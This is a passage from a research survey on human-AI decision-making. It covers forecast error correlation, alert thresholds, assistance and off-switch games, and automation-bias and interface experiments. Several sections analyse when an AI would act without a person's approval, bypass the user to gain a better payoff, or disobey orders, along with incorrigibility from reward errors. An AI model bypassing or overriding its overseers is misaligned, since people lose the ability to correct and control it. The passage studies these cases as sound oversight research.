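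If the person knew all the correlations, any new information in the AI's forecast would help. Without that knowledge, they can be sure of improving if the AI's forecasts have at least some minimum positive relationship with the truth and its errors are not positively correlated with the person's own. They improve their forecast by adding a small multiple of the part of the AI's forecast that their own does not already predict.

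If the errors may be positively correlated, a safe improvement exists only when

γ < δ*v*.

Here γ is the largest covariance between the two errors that the person considers possible, δ is the smallest covariance between the AI's forecasts and the truth, and *v* is the share of the variance in the person's own forecasts that is noise. If δ is 0.5 and *v* is 0.4, γ has to stay below 0.2 for the AI's advice to be safe to use. A more accurate person can share less error with the AI, so if *v* is 0.1, γ has to stay below 0.05.

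Byun and Wilder then measured the correlation for GPT-5, a 2025 model from OpenAI. On ForecastBench, a set of questions about future events with 7,383 human forecasts, the correlation between human and model errors was 0.96. On predicting the results of 43 social science survey experiments, it was 0.22. The yes-or-no format of the forecasting questions may explain part of the higher figure. Two forecasters who answer "50 per cent" to every such question make identical errors, even if neither has copied the other.

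On ForecastBench, statistically rescaling the human forecasts cut their mean squared error from 0.514 to 0.154, and adding GPT-5's forecasts did not reduce it further. Prompts that told the model to correct human errors or reason differently seldom helped much. Only one of 12 combinations of prompt and task made the correlation between human and model errors negative. That prompt asked for contrarian reasoning about the survey experiments, and it reduced the combined error by about 6 per cent. Newer models may share more or fewer errors with people. The same paper notes that experiments typically fail to find complementarity, and shared errors could be one reason.

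### Setting an alert threshold

Designers of tools that only flag possible problems have to choose a threshold. A more sensitive setting catches more real problems but also raises more false alarms. As with autocorrect, the best threshold depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is, but because a person makes the final decision, it also depends on how that person reacts to the flags.

Suppose a text has ten misspellings. A sensitive spell checker flags all ten and also ten correct words, while a more specific one flags six of the misspellings and two correct words. Both writers in the table fix every misspelling that the tool flags.

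| | Unflagged errors they find | Falsely flagged words they spoil | Errors left, sensitive setting | Errors left, specific setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong speller | 50% | 5% | 0.5 | 2.1 |
| Weak speller | 25% | 50% | 5 | 4 |

The strong speller can dismiss a false alarm at a glance, so the extra flags do little harm, while the weak speller wrongly changes half of the words they mark. But if the strong speller found every unflagged error, the specific setting would be better for them too, leaving 0.1 errors instead of 0.5.

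*Improving Human Decisions by Adjusting the Alerting Thresholds for Computer Alerting Tools* (Gadala, Strigini and Ayton, 2021) describes the same difficulty with collision warnings in cars. Novice drivers miss more dangers, so the sensitive setting might suit them, but they may also brake sharply at false alarms. The better setting in dry weather could be the worse one in rain, so the paper recommends testing each tool on its actual users.

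In one experiment, 47 people edited easy and difficult passages using a simulated spell checker with two settings. The checker made the same total number of errors on both, but the sensitive setting missed fewer mistakes and the specific setting raised fewer false alarms. On easy passages, the better editors left 30 per cent fewer mistakes with the sensitive setting than with the specific one, while the weaker editors did better with the specific setting. On difficult passages, the weaker editors did better with the sensitive setting, and the choice of setting made little difference to the better editors.

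The evidence for the pattern on easy passages is fairly weak. It was statistically significant in one of two analyses of those passages that counted wrong final words, and in neither of the two that counted only whether people detected the errors. The broader finding that the best setting depends on ability and difficulty together has better support, as it was significant in three of four analyses. Letting users choose did not solve the problem either, since the 35 people who preferred one setting were not significantly more likely to pick the one that suited them.

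### Assistance games

So far we have assumed that the person and the system share the same definition of a right answer. Often, though, the main difficulty is that the system lacks information about what the person wants. Researchers model this as an assistance game, in which a person and a machine share one reward but only the person knows what it depends on. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) is the best-known version; *AssistanceZero* (2025) also credits earlier work by Fern and colleagues on "hidden-goal" problems. The machine starts with probabilities over the person's possible goals and updates them based on what the person does.

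In their example, a person wants paperclips and staples in some proportion. The person makes two items, and then a robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose the person values a staple at 0.51 and a paperclip at 0.49. If they considered only their own turn, they would make two staples, worth 1.02, and the robot would conclude that they prefer staples and make 90, worth 45.9. If they make one of each instead, they give up 0.02 on their own turn, but the robot learns that they value the two about equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50. The person gains about 4 by teaching the robot, although teaching isn't an explicit goal of the game.

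Spell-checker users do something similar when they add a surname to the dictionary instead of ignoring the red line. But the mathematics assumes a great deal about both the person and the assistant. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) assumes that the person can work out the robot's current beliefs and choose actions accordingly, which few users of a real assistant could do.

Assistance games have also been computationally hard to solve. Earlier work mostly used small grid worlds with about ten possible goals or fewer, while *AssistanceZero* handles an environment with about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) gives efficient methods for the person and the assistant to learn near-optimal behaviour over repeated rounds.

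### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when a machine that aims only to benefit a person would seek that person's approval before acting. The machine can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to allow it or switch the machine off.

Suppose a coding agent is considering whether to delete a folder of files that look like leftovers. There is a 90 per cent chance that the user doesn't need the folder, in which case deleting it saves them 10 minutes. If they do need it, they lose 10 minutes when there is a backup and 100 minutes when there isn't. The table gives the average number of minutes saved.

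| | With a backup | Without a backup |
|---|---|---|
| Delete at once | 8 | −1 |
| Switch off | 0 | 0 |
| Ask a user who is always right | 9 | 9 |
| Ask a user who is right 95% of the time | 8.5 | 8.1 |
| Ask a user who is right 90% of the time | 8 | 7.1 |
| Ask a user who is right 80% of the time | 7 | 5.2 |

If a user is always right, a machine that asks before acting keeps the good outcomes and avoids the bad ones. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting for such a user's decision is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the machine's estimates allow that the action could be either good or bad. If those estimates leave no uncertainty about what the user wants, waiting gains nothing, and it is worse on average if the user might choose wrongly.

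The theorem describes what an ideal machine would have reason to do, whereas current coding agents mostly follow an approval policy.

The advantage of asking shrinks as the user makes more mistakes. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) shows that the machine's best choice depends on five quantities: the chance that the action is good, the average gain if it is, the average loss if it isn't, and the person's chance of deciding correctly in each case. When gain and loss are equal, as in the column with a backup, asking beats acting only if the user is right more often than the agent, which is the joint-accuracy condition with *a* and *c* equal. If the agent is right 99 per cent of the time, the user must be right more than 99 per cent of the time. Without a backup, asking is the best choice if the user is right more than about 53 per cent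 of the time.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a kinder model of human error, in which people slip mostly when little is at stake. If the machine's belief about the action's value follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², its gain from waiting is

σ²*R* − |μ|*K*.

*R* measures how strongly the person's willingness to allow the action rises with its true value, and *K* is the chance that the person overrides the machine's best guess. If the person presses the switch at random, *R* is zero and waiting for their decision can only do harm. The paper's example is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer its passenger an off switch. Donahue and colleagues' fixed-weight result has the same basis, since an override is only useful if it is more likely when the machine is wrong.

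A designer could make a machine ask more often by making it less certain, but a needlessly uncertain machine is less useful, and the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from. Prompts also take up the user's time. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) notes that the main results require human feedback to take no time or effort. In the folder example, if a prompt takes one minute to answer, asking has no advantage when there is a backup, even with a perfect user. Without a backup, asking still saves eight minutes.

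*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) proves that if people sometimes give bad orders, a robot that works out what they want from those orders can do better for them than one that always obeys. In the paper's simulations, the robot obeys less as it learns, until it follows only the orders that are best for the person. This raises the question of how long such a machine would remain assistive.

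That proof assumes that the robot has the right model of human preferences. If the model omits something the person cares about, the robot disobeys too often, and the person may be better off with a robot that simply obeys. If the model instead includes irrelevant considerations, the robot becomes more obedient, so Milli and colleagues recommend richer models and erring on the side of obedience. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) examines a related weakness, in which programming errors make the robot's version of the reward differ from the person's. Such errors can undermine the argument for waiting, which depends on the robot treating a "stop" as evidence about what the person values.

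Even a perfectly rational person may not get the final say if the machine knows something they don't. In an example from Garber and colleagues, a user wants an assistant to run code that deletes some files. Only the user knows which version of the operating system is running, and only the assistant knows which version the code suits. All four combinations are equally likely, with these payoffs if the code runs and zero if it doesn't:

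| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, without saying which code it has, the user should refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, for an average payoff of 1. The average payoff rises to 1.75 if the assistant runs the older code without asking and asks only about the newer code. At worst, the older code fails harmlessly, whereas the newer code can crash the computer.

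A more informative prompt removes the assistant's reason to bypass the user. If the prompt shows which version the code is for, the user can allow only the two good combinations, and the average payoff rises to 2. In general, a side that knows everything the other knows can safely decide alone. Partial improvements are less predictable. Garber and colleagues construct games in which giving the user more information, or letting the assistant send a short message, means the assistant asks less often under the best strategy. The average payoff never falls in these games, so a designer who judges prompts only by results could reduce the user's say without noticing.

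## Experiments on catching wrong suggestions

The formulas in the previous section take a person's chance of repairing a wrong suggestion as given, but experiments can measure it. In several of the experiments below, people with a tool did better than unaided people when the tool was right and worse when it was wrong. Whether their overall score rose or fell depended largely on how often the tool was right.

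### Early cockpit experiments

Research on automation bias began with aircraft. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students flew eight short simulated flights. They followed a moving target with a joystick, watched four gauges and pressed a button at each waypoint. Half had an automated aid that announced events and told them what to do. These students knew that the aid could fail and that the instruments were always right. The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events and gave a wrong instruction for another six.

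Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions, although instruments on the same screen contradicted them. Blind faith is a poor explanation for this, because the students afterwards estimated the aid's reliability at about 82 per cent, below the actual 94 per cent.

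Even so, the students with the aid scored higher overall, getting 88.7 events right out of 100, compared with 83.7 for those without it. They got about 11 more events right where the aid worked and about 6 fewer where it failed. An airline that compared only the totals would have correctly concluded that the aid improved performance, but would not have learned that its crews now missed about 40 per cent of the events the aid missed.

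### Spelling and grammar checkers

Writers face the same problem with much less at stake. In an experiment with Word 2003, 65 students at a university in the north-eastern United States edited a business letter, 37 with the spelling and grammar checker on and 28 with it off. The experimenters divided the students into stronger and weaker writers at the median of their verbal scores on university admission tests. The letter contained 15 test items: five errors that Word flagged, five correct passages that it wrongly flagged, and five errors that it missed, such as the "role-out" mentioned earlier.

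| | Checker off | Checker on |
|---|---|---|
| Errors that Word flagged | Stronger writers left fewer | Both groups improved, and the weaker writers caught up |
| Correct passages that Word flagged | Both groups did about equally well | Both groups did worse, whatever their ability |
| Errors that Word did not flag | Stronger writers left far fewer | Stronger writers left about twice as many as before, and did no better than weaker ones |

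The experimenters had expected false alarms to mislead only the weaker writers. In one false alarm, Word flagged the correct sentence "Multiple regression was run" and suggested "regressions". A writer who accepted the suggestion then saw a line under "was". Changing "was" to "were" removed the last underline and left a grammatical sentence with a different meaning.

The unflagged errors are more troubling, because the stronger writers found most of them when the checker was off. The example of alert thresholds in the previous section assumed that a strong speller finds half the unflagged errors whatever the tool does. This experiment suggests that the share drops when a tool is marking errors, presumably because a page without red lines looks finished.

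The sizes of these effects are uncertain because the experiment had 65 people divided into four groups. Unlike real letters, the test letter also contained equal numbers of each kind of item, so the experiment cannot show whether a writer should turn the checker off. Someone who makes many simple typos and few errors like "role-out" may well do better with it on.

In *Effects of trust and perceived self-efficacy on aided judgement* (2025), participants made a series of language judgements with a fictional text-editing aid. The study used signal detection theory to measure how readily they accepted the aid's advice. Those with a more reliable aid accepted its advice more readily, as did those who already trusted similar software. Participants were more confident when they were right than when they were wrong, but they were overconfident overall.

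*Automated Assistance and Perceptions of Trust and Confidence*, a 2022 doctoral thesis from the University of Bath, covers five experiments of this type. Users could tell how well the aid was doing even without feedback on whether its advice had been right, but they still underused a highly reliable aid.

### The average of 106 experiments

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments to find out whether people and AI generally do better together. Each experiment measured the person alone, the AI alone and the two together. The table gives Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

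| Person and AI together, compared with | *g* | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| The person alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| The better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The better of the two, when deciding between options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| The better of the two, when creating something | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| The better of the two, when the person was better alone | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
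| The better of the two, when the AI was better alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

People did better with the AI than without it, but on average the pair did worse than whichever of the two was better alone, so pairs that beat both were the exception. Pairs looked more promising at creating things, such as text or images, than at choosing from a list of options. That difference was statistically significant, but the gain on creative tasks rests on only 34 results and could be zero. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work contains routine parts that the AI can take over, whereas in most of the decision experiments the person and the AI each made the whole decision and the person then made the final choice. Only three of the experiments assigned the person and the AI separate parts of the task in advance.

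Whether the person or the AI was better alone mattered more than the type of task. One research group used the same interface for several tasks, with an AI that was right 73 per cent of the time on each. People alone spotted 55 per cent of fake hotel reviews, and with the AI they reached 69 per cent, still below the AI's 73. On bird photographs, people scored 81 per cent alone and 90 per cent with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues argue that this is because people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to overrule the AI. That fits Donahue and colleagues' condition that a decision should rely on the person mainly where the person is better.

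The experiments in this meta-analysis were published between January 2020 and June 2023, so they predate today's general-purpose assistants and coding agents. As models improve, more tasks fall into the group where the AI is better alone, and the human-AI pair lost the most in that group. The results also varied widely, and experimenters chose the tasks, so the average doesn't predict how any particular product will perform. Showing an explanation or the AI's confidence made no significant difference on average, which is discouraging for designers who hoped either would help people spot errors.

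### How an average can hide missed errors

The meta-analysis compares overall performance, which says little about the catch rate. In the previous section's notation, accuracy is *pa* + (1 − *p*)*c*, where *p* is the share of questions the tool gets right, and *a* and *c* are the person's accuracy on the questions it gets right and wrong. These can be measured for people who never see the tool as well as for people who do. If seeing the tool changes *a* by Δ*a* and *c* by Δ*c*, accuracy changes by

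*p*Δ*a* + (1 − *p*)Δ*c*.

When the tool is right on 90 per cent of questions (*p* = 0.9), a gain of 5 percentage points in people's accuracy on those questions cancels a loss of 45 points on the rest. People could therefore go from correcting 50 per cent of the tool's errors to correcting 5 per cent, and an experimenter who recorded only overall accuracy would report no effect.

For *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected 35,613 judgements from 416 online raters on 3,957 questions. Raters had to decide, for example, whether an AI system's message was deceptive, whether a household robot should refuse an order, or which statements about a culture were true. Sampura Research led the project, with members from Stanford, the UK AI Security Institute and many other institutions.

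Some raters worked alone. Others saw up to three candidate answers from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, each with a short rationale, in random order and without the model's confidence. The remaining raters worked through sub-questions written by Google's Gemini 3 Flash, which had already filled in the answers it was confident about. The table shows the published percentages as numbers per 1,000 questions. The human answer is the most common answer among three raters.

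| Form of help | Questions | Right without help | Right with help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate answers from Sonnet | 653 that Sonnet gets right | 498 | 546 |
| | 347 that Sonnet gets wrong | 127 | 71 |
| | All 1,000 | 625 | 617 |
| Sub-questions from Gemini | 634 that Gemini gets right | 493 | 565 |
| | 366 that Gemini gets wrong | 132 | 80 |
| | All 1,000 | 625 | 645 |

Overall accuracy changed by at most two percentage points. On the questions the model got wrong, accuracy fell from 37 to 21 per cent with Sonnet's help and from 36 to 22 per cent with Gemini's. These figures are repair rates, which equal catch rates on yes-or-no questions but can be lower on others. The fall matters most for safety checks. Raters working alone judged 90 per cent of detailed unsafe robot plans correctly, compared with 81 per cent when they had Sonnet's candidates and 85 per cent when they had Gemini's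 sub-questions.

Showing raters the right answer alongside a wrong suggestion did little to help them. On the deception questions, when Sonnet's top candidate was wrong and another was right, raters who chose from the list picked the right one only 11 per cent of the time, far less often than if they had guessed yes or no at random. In one of these conversations, an AI assistant assumed a user was male in an answer about eating disorders. When the user then asked about their own gender, the assistant replied that it had no information about it. All three unaided raters called the reply deceptive. Sonnet's rationale was that the assistant had truthfully said it did not know, and two of the three raters who saw this rationale agreed, even though the correct reading was also on their list.

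Gemini's sub-questions were meant to leave the hard parts to the raters, but for the cultural questions Gemini had already answered 96 per cent of the sub-questions, so the raters mostly reviewed its answers.

These comparisons have weaknesses. Shi and colleagues recruited the groups in separate rounds and cannot show that they assigned people at random, so some of the difference may come from who took part. They also sorted the questions by each model's answers when working alone, which sometimes differed from the advice raters saw. On two sets of factual questions, the models working alone could search the web but the assistants could not. On one of those sets, accuracy fell by 26 points among raters who saw Sonnet's candidates.

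A data-handling fault also nearly produced a false result. The software that read the answers accepted only one way of typing "true" and "false", so it silently dropped 26 per cent of the unaided answers on the cultural questions but almost none of those given with Gemini's help. Before the team fixed it, this fault accounted for most of the apparent benefit of the sub-questions on those questions.

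Unaided raters and models made different mistakes. The correlation between human and model errors was 0.41, compared with 0.60 between the two models, so a person added more as a second opinion than another model did. Someone who always knew whether to believe the unaided raters or Sonnet would have been right 78 per cent of the time, against 65 per cent for Sonnet alone. No such judge was available, so the team tried to choose between human and model answers automatically, using their confidence, in 260 combinations of dataset, signal and source. Even when the team picked the best rule for each combination afterwards, the result averaged 0.3 points below the better single source.

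### Losing "I don't know"

Someone who doubts a suggestion but has no better answer can decline to answer. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested whether people still do this when they can consult an AI model. Their five experiments, with 3,132 participants, used six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*. The researchers chose questions that the model, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always got wrong, so that participants had nothing to gain from following it. Participants could always leave a question blank or say they did not know.

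Participants in the AI groups could ask for the model's answer in the first four experiments and saw it automatically in the fifth. The last three experiments also included groups who won 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining. The table gives the share of questions that people declined to answer.

| Experiment | No AI | AI | No AI, with money | AI, with money |
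|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| 1b | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| 2 | 17% | 1% | 21% | 2% |
| 3 | 32% | 2% | 41% | 8% |
| 4 (advice shown automatically) | 35% | 1% | 39% | 7% |

Without money at stake, people without AI answered 27.5 per cent of the questions correctly, compared with 9.2 per cent for people with it. Wrong guesses on questions people would otherwise have left blank cannot lower the number of right answers, so some people with AI must have missed questions they would otherwise have got right. Confidence nevertheless rose from 30 to 76 on a 100-point scale in the one experiment that measured it.

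Small payments helped somewhat. People asked for advice less often (4.5 times in six questions instead of 5.3, in experiment 3) and got more answers right. But under this payment rule, answering makes sense only if the answer is more likely right than wrong, and people with AI kept answering when it was not. In experiment 4, people who saw no advice would have lost about 4 cents on average over the six questions, and people who saw advice would have lost about 39 cents. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that AI would weaken the effect of money on people's willingness to decline to answer, but they found no sign of this in any of the three experiments. Money made people slightly more willing to decline, with or without AI.

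Participants could not have known that the model was almost always wrong about these films. If they assumed it was right three times out of four, it made sense to answer, and a reliable assistant should make people say "I don't know" less often. The experiments do not show whether people would doubt a usually correct model mainly when it was wrong. Some newer models answered most of these questions correctly, so the results show how people respond to wrong answers, not how often assistants give them.

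### Teachers with the answer key

People can miss an error because they lack the knowledge to see it. To rule out this explanation, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, showed 1,339 Greek teachers a student's exercise from their own subject, with a mark of 5 out of 10 and a list showing which of the five answers were correct. The mark was too harsh in one version, where four answers were correct and the fair mark was 8, and too lenient in the other, where only one was correct and the fair mark was 2. They told each teacher, at random, that the 5 came from either a colleague or an AI grader, and then asked for the teacher's own mark.

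A teacher who left the harsh 5 unchanged would be three points off. On average, teachers ended up 1.4 points off when the 5 was labelled as coming from a colleague and 1.6 points off when it was labelled as coming from the AI. After adjusting for differences between the teachers, Goulas and colleagues estimated that the AI label widened the gap by 0.3 points, or 22 per cent of the gap under the colleague's label. In the lenient version, the averages were 1.9 points for the colleague's label and 1.8 for the AI label, which was not a significant difference.

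Teachers left nearly half of a visible error in place even when the mark carried a colleague's name. Most of the problem was that they deferred to an existing mark, and the AI label added to this in one direction. Without the colleague's label for comparison, researchers could have attributed the whole problem to automation bias.

Teachers rated the AI grader's ability below the colleague's in both versions, so general admiration for AI does not explain the extra deference. The gap in ratings was smaller when the mark was harsh, and Goulas and colleagues suggest that teachers took severity as a sign of competence. But teachers were asked about ability only after they had given their marks, so some may have been justifying a decision they had already made. The label's effect was clearest among teachers who were under 51, had postgraduate degrees, taught humanities or felt confident with technology,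 though the differences between groups were uncertain.

### Stakes, experience and accountability

No student received any of those marks, and the teachers' reward was a 50-cent donation to charity. Such low stakes may explain some of the overreliance reported in the literature. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) compares 13 studies that looked for automation bias, nine of which found it. Five of those nine used online workers on tasks in which they had no stake or expertise, such as predicting whether an offender would commit another crime. The four studies that found no bias all tested experts on tasks from their own work, and three others with suitable experts and tasks found only weak evidence of bias. Thirteen studies are too few to separate the effects of expertise, stakes and task difficulty. The results from the Greek teachers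 also show that experts can defer to a tool on familiar work, at least when nothing depends on the outcome.

People who regularly use an AI tool are not necessarily good at checking its work. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people supervised a coding agent on six tasks each. Two of the tasks contained a silent defect, two a blatant one and two none. Participants resolved the silent defect in 10 of 36 tasks in the first round and 18 of 35 in the second. Those who rated themselves more proficient in Python did better, but those who often delegated work to agents did not.

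Accountability is harder to reproduce in a laboratory than a financial incentive. Mosier, Skitka and Heers had professional pilots fly simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed, and told some of them that they would have to answer for their performance. Telling them this made no significant difference. Pilots who said they felt accountable, whatever they had been told, double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors. Careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable, so the result does not show that an employer could produce the same behaviour with a rule. Some pilots also remembered seeing confirming signals that had never appeared, which makes their accounts of how they checked unreliable.

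Many experiments cannot detect omission errors. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), a comparison of the United States Military Academy with the general public, asked people to identify something, showed them advice and counted how often they switched to a wrong answer. Participants could revise an answer only after receiving advice, so the experiment could not show what they would have missed if the system had given none. The cockpit and Word experiments could detect omission errors because people without the tool worked on the same events and the same letter.

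Experimenters also need far more errors than a good tool makes. If a tool is wrong once in 100 suggestions, someone who reviews 100 of them will see about one error. The aid in the cockpit experiment therefore failed on 12 events in 100, the models in Shi and colleagues' study were wrong on about a third of the questions, and the film advice was wrong almost every time. Frequent errors give people more reason to stay alert, so people may catch a smaller share of errors from tools that seldom fail than they did in these experiments.

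## Experiments on interfaces meant to keep people checking

The formula above suggests that people will check more if checking is easier. Designers have tried both making checking easier and making people put in more effort, with mixed results. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments and counted seven in which an intervention helped people rely on the AI at the right times, five in which it did harm and six with no clear effect.

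### Explanations

Many designers hoped that explanations would expose bad suggestions, because a person could see when the reasoning made no sense. Early results looked promising, but they didn't show that people were checking the suggestions. In one experiment on fake hotel reviews, people working alone judged 51 per cent of the reviews correctly, and people with an AI that explained its suggestions judged 75 per cent correctly, but the AI alone scored 87 per cent. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, found the same pattern in all the earlier studies they tabulated. When an AI is that much better than its users, anything that makes them agree with it more often will raise their scores, even if they have stopped judging its suggestions.

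Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally good. Their 1,626 participants decided whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered logic questions from the US law school admission test. Everyone who had the AI's help saw its answer and its confidence, and some also saw an explanation. For the reviews, the explanation usually highlighted the words that had influenced the AI most. On the beer reviews, people scored 82 per cent alone and the AI scored 84 per cent. People with the AI's help scored 89 per cent when they saw its answer and confidence, and 88 per cent when they also saw the highlights.

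On the beer reviews and the law questions, highlights explaining the AI's preferred answer raised people's accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong. Book reviews were an exception, perhaps because most of the AI's mistakes there were easy to see and people learned from them to discount its answers.

A highlighted phrase supports only one verdict. A mostly negative review often contains some praise, and a program that has to explain a "positive" verdict will highlight that praise. Highlighting evidence for both verdicts did not significantly improve accuracy, and neither did having a person choose the highlights.

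Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argued that people have good reason to ignore an explanation that takes as much work to check as the task itself. In five studies, 731 people had to find which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80 per cent of the time. Some participants also saw its route drawn on the maze, and the route went through a wall whenever the suggestion was wrong.

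The drawn route made no clear difference to overreliance on small and medium mazes, but reduced it on mazes of 50 by 50 squares, which take a long time to solve but little time to check against a line. A route written out in words ("left, up, right") was no better than the suggestion alone. Paying people 50 cents instead of 1 cent for each correct maze also reduced overreliance, which suggests that overreliance is partly a choice about effort. In a small exploratory test, the route turned blue where it crossed the wall, and none of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong exit.

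A maze route is an unusually good explanation because it is a complete argument for the answer and one visible flaw refutes it, unlike highlighted words in a review, which can't show whether the answer is right or wrong. The blue line is more a test of people than a practical design, since a program that could detect the wall crossing would not have suggested that exit. The test shows that people will reject a wrong answer once they can easily see the error.

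### Answering before seeing the advice

Cognitive forcing makes people think before they can rely on the AI, for example by asking for their own answer first or making them wait for the AI's. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, found that such designs reduced overreliance compared with simply showing explanations. But Vasconcelos and colleagues, summarizing the experiment, point out that people also followed correct advice less often. Participants did best with the designs they liked and trusted least, which is a problem for a company that wants people to keep using its product. The benefit was larger for people who enjoy effortful thinking.

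Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested whether forcing people to give their own answer first would help them notice that an AI system was failing. They asked 48 physicians, including 18 final-year medical students, to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. Half, chosen at random, saw the AI's answer first. The other half gave their own answer, then saw the AI's and could change their minds. The researchers told everyone that the AI had been 96 per cent accurate in validation, but it was right on 90 per cent of the first ten recordings, 60 per cent of the next ten, 50 per cent of the ten after that and none of the last ten.

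The physicians' accuracy fell from 81 per cent in the first block to 58 per cent in the last. Every suggestion in the last block was wrong, so the share of right answers there is also the catch rate. It was 65 per cent for physicians who saw the AI's answer first and 52 per cent, about chance, for those who had to answer first. With 24 people in each group, the gap has a standard error of about 7 points, so forcing physicians to answer first may not have done harm, but the result makes a benefit unlikely.

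When physicians answered first, their initial answers did not become less accurate as the AI got worse. After the first block, though, their final answers were less accurate than their initial ones, so the AI's advice led them to drop more correct diagnoses than it helped them find. Their confidence in their first answers also fell before their trust in the AI did.

Deferring was reasonable, given what the physicians had been told. Suppose a physician is right 75 per cent of the time, believes the AI is right 96 per cent of the time, and assumes that their errors are independent. When the two disagree, the odds that the AI is right are 0.96 × 0.25 to 0.04 × 0.75, or 8 to 1. Answering first shows the physician that they disagree but gives no new information about who is wrong.

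The number of disagreements could have been a warning. This physician would expect to see about three in ten cases but would see seven or eight in the last block. Even then, they might blame their own hearing. Only 6 of the 48 participants mentioned a decline in the system without prompting, and 18 did when asked directly about changes.

Real systems seldom fail this quickly or completely. In the last block, the researchers also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording, so they cannot separate the effects of the mismatch and the wrong advice. They meant the mismatch as an extra clue that the system was broken, which makes the low catch rate more worrying.

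### Showing evidence instead of a verdict

An assistant can also do the searching and leave the judgement to the person. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested this at Google DeepMind with 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini models. Online raters judged whether each sentence was accurate. An AI fact-checker split the sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about them and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence and measured its confidence as the share of runs that gave the most common verdict.

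The fact-checker was right on 88 per cent of all the sentences, but on only about 60 per cent of the 280 where its confidence was 62 per cent or lower. Raters working alone did better on those 280. Jain and colleagues then gave separate groups different parts of the fact-checker's output to see which helped.

| What raters saw | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
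| No help | 71% | 62% |
| Search results only | No clear change | No clear change |
| Search results and selected quotations | 79% | 64% |
| Quotations, reasoning and verdict | 86% | Significantly lower than with no help |
| All of these and the AI's confidence | 84% | Significantly lower than with no help |
| Two full outputs arguing for opposite verdicts | No clear change | No clear change |

Only the selected quotations helped when the AI was right without doing harm when it was wrong. If a sentence gives the year a bridge opened, a rater can compare it with a quotation in seconds. With a page of search results, the rater still has to find the relevant passage, and a rater who sees a verdict may be tempted to skip the comparison. The quotations may also have been sound in many cases where the AI drew the wrong conclusion from them.

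The team then combined the two, accepting the AI's verdict when it was confident and otherwise using the majority vote of raters who saw the quotations. The combination was right on 91.3 per cent of all the sentences, compared with 87.7 per cent for the AI alone and 89.3 per cent for the same combination with unaided raters. This is one of the few clear cases of complementarity in which the AI was better than people overall.

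The quotations no longer made a significant difference in a later round, when raters from the same pool had more practice and their unaided accuracy on the full set had risen from 75 to 83 per cent. Seeing the full output, with verdict and confidence, made raters less accurate than they were without help. People who have learned to find evidence quickly presumably save less time when a machine finds it for them.

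### Second answers, opposing arguments and checklists

Jain then worked with a different team on *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026), which tested other kinds of help on questions about general knowledge, long texts and deception as well as facts. On 122 questions where OpenAI's GPT-5-mini was least confident, some raters saw the model's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. Their accuracy rose from 28 to 38 per cent, about the same as the model's own. It rose by 17 points where the model's preferred answer was right and by 5 points where it was wrong, though the smaller gain was not significant.

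This result is better than that of Shi and colleagues, whose raters saw up to three candidate answers and corrected far fewer of the model's errors than they did alone. The two studies used different models and questions, so the number of candidates may not explain the difference. Xu and colleagues found that the two answers helped most when they saved work, for example by reducing a long text to one specific idea to check. On tedious questions, people used them to avoid checking.

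Another group answered only the parts of each question that the model was unsure about. This raised accuracy by 25 points on questions about long texts, but the group got nothing right on any of the three sets of deception questions. The model had split those into smaller questions that were easier to answer but covered only the surface topic of a conversation, such as gardening advice, and not whether the AI in it was behaving suspiciously.

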